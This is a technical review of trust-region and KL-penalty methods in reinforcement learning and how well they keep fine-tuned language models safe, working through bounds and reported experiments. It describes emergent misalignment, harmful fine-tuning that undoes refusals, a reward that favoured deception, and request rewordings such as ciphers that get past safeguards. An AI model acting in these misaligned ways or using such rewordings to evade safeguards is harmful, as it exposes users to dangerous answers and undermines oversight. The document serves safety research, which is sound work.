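The advantage of an action is how much more total reward it brings than the old policy's average in the same state, if the old policy takes over afterwards. The new policy's exact gain over the old one is the sum of its actions' advantages across the states it visits. Before an update, however, a developer has data only from the old policy and doesn't know which states the new one will visit. Trust-region methods therefore estimate the gain using the states the old policy visited, and this estimate is called a surrogate objective.

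The surrogate gives the correct value for the first action on which the two policies differ, because both reach the same states up to then. Errors come only from later differences. If the policies differ with a small probability α at each step, the chance of two or more differences is roughly proportional to α², so halving α cuts the error to about a quarter.

Sham Kakade and John Langford turned this into a guarantee in 2002. Their new policy follows the old one with probability 1−α and a more rewarding one with probability α. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give a simplified version in which the true performance is at least the surrogate minus

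2·A·γ·α² / (1−γ)².

The discount factor γ makes each step count slightly less than the one before, so roughly 1/(1−γ) steps matter. A is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the more rewarding policy's expected advantage. With γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.2 points of total reward when α is 1 per cent and up to 20 points when α is 10 per cent.

### From the theorem to TRPO

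Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any two policies:

performance ≥ surrogate − 4·A·γ/(1−γ)² · (KL(old‖new) in the worst state),

where A is now the largest advantage of any single action. An algorithm that maximises the right side at every update never makes the policy worse, however many updates it runs, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

The bound guarantees improvement only when the policy update is very small. With the same γ and A, it subtracts 3,960 points for each nat of KL divergence in the worst state. If that divergence is K, Pinsker's inequality limits the surrogate's gain to less than 20·√(K/2), so the gain can exceed the penalty only if K is below about 0.000013 nats.

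Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore departs from the theorem. It replaces the penalty with a cap of δ on the divergence, which it averages over the states the old policy visited instead of taking the value at the worst state. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 nats in all their experiments, nearly 800 times the figure above. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk with TRPO, but never learned to hop or walk forward with a similar method that used a fixed penalty coefficient. Capping the divergence at the worst state was feasible only in the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower. TRPO's KL divergence also takes the old policy as its first argument, so it gives little weight to actions that the old policy almost never took.

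### A bound on cost

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the approach to safety. Their agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. Each update chooses the policy with the best surrogate reward, among those whose surrogate cost is within d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. They prove that the expected cost after the update is at most

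d + √(2δ) · γ · c / (1−γ)².

Here c is the largest expected cost advantage in any state, where the advantage measures how much the new policy's choice of action there changes the expected future cost. Unlike TRPO's theorem, this bound uses the average divergence, which the algorithm limits.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 nats and c = 0.1, the theorem's bound on the violation is √(2δ)γc/(1 − γ)² = (0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1)/0.01² ≈ 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is larger than any violation a policy could produce.

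The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because costs add up over time and because a small change in behaviour can lead the agent into different states for the rest of the episode. The value of c is 0.1 throughout the table.

| Discount γ | Largest possible cost | Violation allowed at 0.01 nats | Step size that keeps the violation below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.006 nats |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats |
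| 0.995 | 200 | 563 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,100 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the method and depends on the discount in the same way. According to the paper, neither version of the theory covers errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

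Repeated updates do not weaken this bound, because it starts from the fixed limit d, not the previous policy's cost. The algorithm measures the current cost before each update and allows a smaller increase if the policy is already near the limit. But the bound holds only if some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint, and after a bad enough step there may be no such policy.

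### Why the method can still work

In tests on simulated robots, constrained policy optimisation kept costs close to the limit. One task rewarded running in a wide circle but required the robot to stay within a narrow strip, and another rewarded collecting apples while avoiding bombs. Another method, which gradually adjusted a penalty, often overshot or undershot the limit. With a fixed penalty, the results were very sensitive to the coefficient. On the circle task, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a coefficient of 1 and never learned to get any reward with a coefficient of 5.

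The bound is so much worse than these results because it assumes that the update changes the policy in the most harmful way its divergence allows. Optimizing reward under a cost constraint usually doesn't favor such a change.

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm also shrinks a proposed step until the estimated cost and divergence meet their limits. If no acceptable step exists, it makes an update that only reduces cost. In most tasks, the cost also includes a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, so it can rise before a violation happens.

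These safeguards work only if violations are common enough to measure. The humanoid robot collected 50,000 steps per update, or about 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each. A harm that occurs in one episode in a thousand would be missing from about 95 per cent of those batches, and the measured cost in those batches would be zero.

### Surrogate errors over thousands of tokens

Language-model training normally has no discount, so the response length T serves as the horizon. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) define δ as the largest KL divergence at any token, in any context, between the policy that generated the samples and the policy in training. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical argument limits the surrogate's error to T(T−1)δ, which is about 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001.

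Each token's share of the error depends on how much the policies differ at that token and in the text they write before it. The classical argument bounds the difference in the preceding text in proportion to that text's length. Li and colleagues apply the chain rule to that text and then Pinsker's inequality, so their bound on the difference grows only with the square root of the length, and their bound on the total error for a response of T tokens grows with T^1.5. Another of their bounds uses the divergence of the whole response at every position and grows with T if that divergence is fixed.

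| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Pinsker on the preceding text | T^1.5 | 35 |
| KL of the whole response | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation of the whole response | T | 4.1 |

The last two rows assume that the whole response has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and a total variation distance of 0.05. The final row also assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.005 at each token.

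Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous and stress that 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677. The reduction is large mathematically, but 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1 points.

In this example, the total variation distance over whole responses gives a much stronger guarantee by itself. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.05 means the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05. Much of the trouble with long sequences comes from the surrogate, which adds up separate estimates for thousands of tokens. A safety argument doesn't need the surrogate if someone can establish the divergence over whole responses, although that still covers only one update.

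### Discarding whole responses

The policies can differ even before an update changes any parameters, because developers generate text with one software system and train with another, and the two systems round numbers slightly differently. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it uses. In an example from Li and colleagues, this makes a token's probability 0.9 in one system and about 0.001 in the other.

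Their remedy, trust region masking, has three steps:

1. Compute the exact KL divergence at every position of each sampled response, using the full set of token probabilities from both policies.
2. Find the largest of these values.
3. If it exceeds δ, discard the whole response from the update.

Masking accepts a response only if the divergence is within δ at every position, and δ does not have to shrink for longer responses. But the error bound requires the divergence to stay within δ in every context the policies can reach, including those outside the accepted responses. Masking can't ensure this, because it removes data without changing either policy. Li and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate above 70 per cent and treat a high rate as evidence that the requirement is met, but each rejected response contains a reachable context where the divergence exceeds δ.

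They also argue that masking individual tokens is inadequate because it leaves the divergence between the policies unchanged. Masking whole responses doesn't change the divergence either, but it does keep badly mismatched samples out of the gradient.

The rule also discards long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the rule keeps about 66 per cent of 4,096-token responses but only 2 per cent of 40,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response, which reduce this bias but give weaker guarantees.

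Their experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Masking with a threshold of 0.05 nats kept training stable, while PPO's ratio clipping worsened the mismatch between the two systems. That threshold is 500 times the one in the numerical example. With the same whole-response divergence of 0.01 nats, it would raise the 8.2 in the table to 183. The results support masking as a way to stabilise training, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

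### Why clipping does not cap KL

TRPO is expensive for large networks, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* introduced a simpler method, PPO. For each sampled token, let w be the new policy's probability divided by the old policy's, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where ε is often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, pushing the ratio below 0.8 brings none either.

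Clipping removes the incentive to move a sampled token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but it does not keep the ratio within that range. Updates for other tokens change the same network and can push a clipped ratio further out, and clipping does not apply to tokens that were never sampled. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, although a different theory gives it guarantees of improvement.

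A single token's probability ratio is also a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token with a common one. The last column adds the smallest KL divergence that each change implies.

| Token's probability, old to new | Ratio | Effect of clipping at ε = 0.2 | KL(new‖old), at least |
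|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks further increases | 0.036 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | None | 0.43 nats |

Clipping takes effect for the change with the smaller divergence but not for the one whose divergence is 12 times as large. A response with 100 changes of the second kind would have a divergence of at least 43 nats, with no sampled ratio outside the clipping range.

### Constraining the divergence itself

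Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which skips a token's update if the estimated divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. To save memory, the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one together when estimating the divergence. This estimate never exceeds the true divergence but may fall well below it, since it misses changes among the grouped tokens. Like PPO, DPPO blocks some updates but doesn't force the policy back once it has passed the threshold.

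In a stability test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve, methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. Most of the instability came from no more than 0.5 per cent of updates, which cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring response by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates was enough to stabilise training.

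DPPO also trained faster than clipped methods in larger experiments, partly because it gives rare tokens more freedom. In a separate test, removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 sped up learning. This freedom helps the policy find new lines of reasoning, but it is a drawback if the base policy's safety depends on rarely choosing certain tokens. With a total variation threshold of 0.1, a token could rise from one in a million to 10 per cent before DPPO blocked further increases, whereas PPO would stop rewarding the rise at 1.2 in a million. DPPO's KL version is no stricter about such tokens, because it uses KL(old‖new), which is only 0.105 nats for the same rise.

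### What an average per token hides

Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the expected divergence of a whole response can control the largest divergence at any token, and all of their error bounds depend on that maximum. Suppose two policies differ by 1 nat in one context and are identical everywhere else. If that context occurs with probability x, the expected divergence of a whole response is x nats, which approaches zero as the context becomes rarer, but the maximum remains 1 nat.

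Qi and colleagues prove an error bound that uses the expected sum of total variation distances over a response instead of the maximum. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound subtracts four times that sum from the surrogate's gain. But the gain can't be more than twice the sum, so the bound can never guarantee an improvement.

Reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) used answers to competition mathematics problems to compare Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The next-token distribution was almost the same as the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions in the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent in the other version. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

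The few large changes were important. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similar number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed them. The team's percentages show that an average can poorly describe what training changed. They don't show how large the maximum KL divergence is within a trust region, because the team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats, and compared the final models with the base model rather than with the policy one update earlier.

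For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens could mean 0.01 at every token, or 0.5 at 20 tokens and zero at the other 980. The total is 10 nats in both cases, but the per-token maximum is 50 times as high in the second.

Averaging over prompts as well hides large local divergences even more. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a point where π0 begins a harmful answer once in a million times and π does so half the time. In 1,000-token responses, the KL divergence of 6.2 nats at that point adds less than a millionth of a nat to the average per token. Only one response in 20,000 is harmful, but a user who can write such prompts will get a harmful answer half the time.

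## Do KL penalties keep fine-tuned models safe in experiments?

A change confined to rare prompts barely affects an average KL divergence, and a safety test can easily miss it. If a policy departs from π0 by 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and matches it on the rest, the average is 0.005 nats. Yet on those rare prompts, the policy could always give an answer that π0 would give about twice in 10²² attempts. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have a 90 per cent chance of missing all the affected ones.

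### Training with a safety prompt and testing without it

A penalty can also miss a change that depends on context. When Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests, they included a safety instruction in the training prompts but left it out of the test prompts, because users of an open model can't be relied on to include one.

Suppose that with the instruction, the original and trained models both refuse every harmful request in the same words, so the divergence on those requests is zero. Without the instruction, the original might comply 15 per cent of the time and the trained model 50 per cent. That is a divergence of at least 0.34 nats, which the penalty does not include.

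An approximation in their appendix shows how training could produce such a gap. For a small change u in the network's weights, the average divergence is about ½·uᵀFu, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's outputs on the training prompts. If a direction barely affects those outputs, training can move the weights a long way along it with almost no increase in KL, even though the same change may strongly affect the model's outputs in plain chat.

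The run didn't make the model less safe. On 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each, 15.4 per cent of responses were unsafe before training and 15.2 per cent after, a difference well within the margin of error. But the safety score with the instruction rose during training, while the unsafe rate without it hardly changed. The model also solved fewer mathematics problems, 176 of 200 compared with 186 before training, a drop that could just about be due to chance.

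Latif and colleagues had more success with a method that pulls the weights themselves back towards their starting values, equally in every direction, so the pull doesn't depend on the training prompts. They combined it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9 per cent with the pull and 13.8 per cent without it. The starting model was less safe than either, so staying close to it can't by itself explain the improvement. Each figure comes from one training run, and the team had already checked exploratory runs on the same test set.

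### A penalty against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. They called this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model could prevent it.

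The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, each with 5,400 examples of subtly harmful code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.1. They asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They applied the same test to held-out questions from the training domain. The original model's answers to the general questions were misaligned 0.08 per cent of the time.

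| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 52% | 26% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 23% | 9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 52% | 36% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 17% | 7% |

The penalty removed 90 to 92 per cent of the general misalignment on all four datasets, and the answers also became more coherent. But the remaining rates are still roughly 5 to 28 times the original model's. Those ratios are imprecise, because 0.08 per cent is only about one answer in 1,200 and each entry comes from a single run.

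No theorem about KL(π‖π0) predicts this result. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the text of the training examples, so the penalty covered neither the general questions nor the model's answers to them. The protection must have come from how weight changes carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

A coefficient of 0.1 also does little to stop a model learning what the examples teach directly. Suppose every example contains the same token at some point, and π0 gives that token probability p. The loss for that token is −ln q + 0.1 · KL(π‖π0), where q is its probability under π. This loss is lowest when q is about 89 per cent if p is one in 10,000, and 69 per cent if p is one in a million. The last two columns of the table are consistent with this, since the penalised models still gave a good deal of bad advice in the domain they had trained on.

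Two other defences did slightly better on the general questions. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. It cut general misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average. The other mixes in 5 per cent of ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them a much lower probability than an aligned model does, and cut misalignment by 94.3 per cent. A penalty on changes to the model's internal activations had almost no effect.

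Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that, after training with a KL penalty, a small amount of further training without it lets the misalignment spread. A customer who can download a model and keep training it could therefore easily undo the defence.

### What the penalty cost in task learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the defences interfere with harmless learning, using an invented algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0, 1 and 0 per cent, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty scored 48 per cent and the one fine-tuned without it scored 37.

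The penalty did no such damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero before training, 41.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the penalty. In a reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model's score rose from 66 per cent to 91 per cent without a penalty and to 88 per cent with one.

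The model started with zero or near-zero accuracy on both the altered algebra and the Faroese questions, so that can't explain why training failed on only one of them. Perhaps the original model strongly predicts the usual meaning of a plus sign but makes no equally strong prediction about Faroese. By the single-token calculation above, though, a coefficient of 0.1 shouldn't rule out even a very improbable answer, so training may have stopped before reaching the optimum. A developer who applied this penalty to every customer's fine-tuning job would struggle to predict which jobs would fail.

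### Stronger penalties for riskier examples

A fixed coefficient treats a cookery question and a request for a weapon alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, let it vary. A safety critic gives each batch of examples a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the loss is

(1 − β) · (imitation loss) + β · KL(π‖π0), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

The experiments used two critics. A linear classifier estimates risk from the model's internal state before the model generates any text, and a separate language model scores the finished responses.

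If, for instance, β ranges from 0.1 for a batch that looks safe to 0.9 for one that looks dangerous, the weight on KL relative to imitation rises from 0.11 to 9. In the single-token example where p is one in 10,000, the best q then falls from 83 per cent to 2 per cent.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five open models for 20 passes over 300 openly harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Constrained fine-tuning is an existing defence.

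| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Risk-adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Constrained fine-tuning reduced the average from 97 to 8.8 per cent, and the adaptive penalty reduced it further, to 5.4 per cent. The adaptive method also scored better in 23 of 25 comparisons on other safety tests.

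It is hard to say how much of this protection comes from KL divergence. When the critic raises the weight on KL, it lowers the weight on imitation by the same amount, so the model also learns less from the harmful examples. A developer with a reliable critic could discard those examples instead. Harmful examples would be harder for the critic to detect in data like the emergent-misalignment sets, whose creators filtered out obviously harmful answers.

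Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that errors in the critic's risk score reduce performance by an amount at most proportional to the average error. Like average KL, this average can stay small even when the critic is badly wrong about rare cases. For example, a critic that misses one dangerous batch in 10,000 and scores the rest correctly has an average error of at most 0.0001.

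### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. Before and after this training, they gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets and used a classifier to label the responses. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Two 32-billion-parameter models that had instead learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning were 24.8 points worse than their starting model.

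The 3.2-point fall depends heavily on one starting model. On the largest dataset, which has 1,000 requests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses 63 per cent of the time before training, and the two models trained from it improved to 53 and 38 per cent. The other four trained models, which began with better safeguards, all got slightly worse. Three rose by less than 3 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. Harmful responses increased far more in the two models trained with supervised fine-tuning, from the same 9.9 per cent to 28 and 50 per cent. But those two were trained on other teams' datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

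Cho and colleagues also derive a bound on "safety drift", the change in the probability that a response is safe. They picture the model as first choosing one of a finite number of token paths and then writing a response along it. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- Once the prompt and path are fixed, the probability g of a correct answer and the probability s of a safe one are fixed too, and training doesn't alter them.
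- Training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

At that optimum, each path's probability is proportional to its old probability times w = e^(g/λ), and the drift is

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are both under π0. They present the absolute value of this as an upper limit, though it is an equality. If a path's safety and its success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all. If they are not, the drift is at most √χ². This worst-case limit leaves out the factor √(p(1−p)) that made the earlier χ² bound useful for rare harms. With χ² equal to 1 and a one-in-a-million harm, √χ² allows a rise of 100 percentage points and the earlier bound a rise of 0.1.

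The zero-drift result therefore depends on independence, and at the coefficients used, a slight departure from it could be disastrous. The 32-billion-parameter model had λ = 0.001, at which one extra percentage point of success multiplies a path's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose an unsafe path has a base probability of one in a million. If it succeeds one percentage point more often than every other path, its probability at the optimum is about 2 per cent. If it succeeds two points more often, that probability exceeds 99 per cent. Training may stop well short of the optimum, in which case the theorem doesn't apply either.

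The argument for independence is that a well-designed reward is zero outside its own task. When someone asks for help with a crime, a mathematics reward gives every response the same score, so the exact optimum leaves π0's behaviour on that request unchanged. This argument treats each prompt as a separate problem, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Emergent misalignment is a clear case of training on one subject changing the answers on another.

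The KL penalty probably contributed little to the good results, since coefficients as small as 0.001 and 0.0001 guarantee almost nothing about the divergence. Further comparisons varied the algorithm, model size and task.

A better explanation may be the tendency of reinforcement learning to stay close to the original model, which Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor. The link they found between divergence and forgetting is weaker evidence about safety, because they measured KL(π0‖π). If the probability of a harm rises from one in a million to 1 per cent and nothing else changes, this divergence is only 0.01 nats. Forgetting also differs from harm, since a model can lose some chemistry ability without becoming dangerous, or keep all its skills and become willing to use them for fraud.

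### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models and one Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics at various learning rates and for one or two passes through the data. Safety scores fell as the divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models lost less. In a wider set of 48 runs on the Mistral model, most ended with a divergence of between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's general helpfulness collapsed as well.

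KL divergence was thus a reasonable measure of how much safety a model had lost, but the values were far too high to guarantee safety. Even 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response, which is enough for a one-in-a-million harm to become more likely than not.

They used the observation to design a method called fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO). It assumes that someone will later turn the safety-trained policy π into another policy Q, anywhere within a KL budget, and it trains π to do well even for the worst such Q. With κ as a constant that sets the degree of caution, this amounts to maximising

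−κ · ln E_π[ e^(−r/κ) ],

minus the usual penalty for divergence from the model before safety training.

Suppose one policy always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another scores 1 on 95 per cent of responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95, but at κ = 0.2 the formula gives it 0.58 and the first policy 0.9. Later training can amplify the second policy's occasional failures, and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats would be enough to raise them from 5 to 89 per cent of responses.

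Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with ordinary GRPO and with FRPO, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. When later fine-tuning had moved the models only a little, the GRPO models had slightly higher safety scores. After more fine-tuning, the FRPO models were safer, and this held across the 48 runs on Mistral. After mathematics training, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on the new task and the GRPO version 55.5, so the protection didn't come from learning less. An earlier method that makes a model unlearn harmful content preserved safeguards better than FRPO after mathematics training, but not after training on general instructions.

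FRPO also helped preserve mathematical skill. Models trained on mathematics initially scored about 73 per cent on a test of 500 problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model fell to 42 per cent and the best FRPO model to 64.5 per cent, though their coding scores were almost identical.

Sabbaghi and colleagues report that a weaker KL penalty during safety training, which let the policy move further from its reference, helped FRPO find policies whose safety lasted better. The reference models had weak safeguards, so staying close to them preserved little safety. A strong penalty makes sense for preserving good behaviour the model already has, but it can get in the way when training is meant to add that behaviour.

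Their theory fits the experiments less well than it seems to. A rule of thumb sets κ to the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the KL budget for later fine-tuning. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and budgets from 0.02 to 0.3 nats, the rule gives a κ between 0.09 and 0.35, which includes the 0.2 that worked best. But the theory defines ρ for a whole response, and these budgets are per token. For 200-token responses, ρ would be between 4 and 60 nats, and the rule would give a κ between 0.006 and 0.025. The budget is also an average over prompts. They chose an average so that later training could change the model a great deal on its own task, but it also allows a large change on a few dangerous prompts.

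### What a fixed set of prompts can detect

The largest effects in these studies are too big to be noise. A fall in misaligned answers from 25 to 2 per cent, repeated on several datasets, is good evidence that a penalty can protect a model from common failures. Smaller differences are less reliable. Latif and colleagues ran the same 200-prompt test twice on the same saved models with the same recorded settings, taking the most likely token at each step. The GRPO model was 3 percentage points less safe than the original in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second, because tiny numerical differences had led the models to give different responses. The gap of a few points between the KL penalty and its rivals in the emergent-misalignment tests could easily be noise of this kind.

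Results also depend on whether training rewards harmful behaviour. In most of these experiments, the data or reward did not directly encourage harmful answers to the test questions. But the reward for Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher favoured the unwanted behaviour, and the model used almost its entire KL budget on that behaviour. Low harm after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when deception can raise its reward.

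Users can also reword harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. Latif and colleagues rewrote a standard set of harmful requests in 20 styles, including slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13 per cent of the original requests and 92 per cent in the most effective style. For the original VibeThinker-3B, the rate rose from 39 to 59 per cent. For the version trained with the pull on its weights, it rose only from 19 to 23 per cent, so safety training can carry over to new wordings, at least in these 20 styles. The figures for the two versions may come from different sampling or judging settings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

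## Can data turn a divergence bound into a certificate?

The limits on harm in earlier sections assume that a policy uses all of its allowed divergence to cause harm. If a developer has sampled responses from π0 and recorded which ones caused harm, those records can replace this worst-case assumption. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to choose a cap on the likelihood ratio. The developer specifies a tolerable rate of harm instead of guessing which divergence would produce it.

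### Choosing the cap from recorded harm

The average loss under any policy equals the average, under π0, of the likelihood ratio times the loss. A loss is a number that measures harm, such as 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. A response that the new policy would write three times as often therefore counts three times. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample n responses from π0 and record the loss of each. These are the calibration data.
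2. For a candidate cap M, define a constrained policy by giving each response the smaller of π(y) and M·π0(y), then dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one.
3. Estimate the constrained policy's average loss by reweighting the calibration data. Include one imaginary response with the largest possible loss and weight, to stand for the next response, whose loss nobody knows yet.
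4. Start with a cap so small that the constrained policy is π0 itself. Raise it until the adjusted loss exceeds the tolerance α, and keep the last cap that passed.
5. In use, draw a response from π and accept it with probability M·π0(y)/π(y), or always if that exceeds 1. After a rejection, draw again.

The search starts from the smallest cap so that a cap is accepted only if every smaller cap also passes. A developer who instead estimated the loss at every cap and chose the largest that looked safe would tend to pick one whose loss was underestimated by chance.

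Suppose a medical assistant gives plain answers 80 per cent of the time under π0 and 24 per cent under π, detailed answers 18 and 36 per cent, and speculative answers 2 and 40 per cent. The likelihood ratios of π to π0 are then 0.3, 2 and 20. Every speculative answer contains a false claim, and no other answer does. The developer tolerates false claims in at most 10 per cent of answers, and the calibration data happen to contain the three kinds of answer in exactly π0's proportions.

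| Cap M | False answers under the constrained policy | Adjusted loss, 1,000 calibration answers | Adjusted loss, 100 calibration answers | Draws from π accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 44% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 64% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 66% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 68% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 100% |

At M = 3, the smaller values are 0.24, 0.36 and 0.06, so Z is 0.66 and each speculative answer has a weight of 3/0.66, or 4.5. The 20 speculative answers and the imaginary one contribute 95.5 of the total weight of 1,004.5, or 9.5 per cent. The largest whole-number cap the developer can use is 3 with 1,000 calibration answers but only 2 with 100, because the imaginary answer makes up a larger share of the total weight in a small sample.

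Dividing by Z means that M is not the largest ratio in the final policy. At M = 3, a false answer is 4.5 times as likely under the final policy as under π0.

The calibration data make a large difference when training favours harmless responses. If the 20 false answers had been among the plain ones, which π gives less often, the adjusted loss at M = 20 would be 2.5 per cent, and the developer could deploy π unchanged. The bound q ≤ M·p would still allow 40 per cent, because it does not depend on which answers are false.

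### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how unstable the chosen cap is. Roughly, ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration response replaces another. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The average loss of π0 is at most α.
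- Every loss lies between 0 and B, and someone can measure it.
- The environment and the mix of prompts don't change between calibration and use.
- The developer can compute each policy's probabilities, and no policy gives zero probability to something another policy can do.
- The smallest cap passes the test on the calibration data.

The proof does not require an assumption about how harm varies with the cap. Raising M by 1 per cent changes each response's probability by at most about 1 per cent, and the developer can verify this from the policies alone.

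The extra term can be significant. In the example, a finer search with 1,000 answers would settle on a cap of 3.17, and replacing one harmless calibration answer with a false one would lower it by about 5 per cent, to 3.03. If every replacement changed the cap by that much, the guarantee would be about 14.5 per cent instead of 10. Most replacements swap one harmless answer for another and affect the cap much less, but the theorem doesn't give a value for ε. Prinster and colleagues describe how to account for the term by running the search with a stricter α.

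The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If nine sets in ten led to a policy with a 5 per cent loss and the tenth led to one with a 55 per cent loss, the average would be 10 per cent. A developer with one calibration set can't tell whether it led to the 5 per cent loss or the 55 per cent loss.

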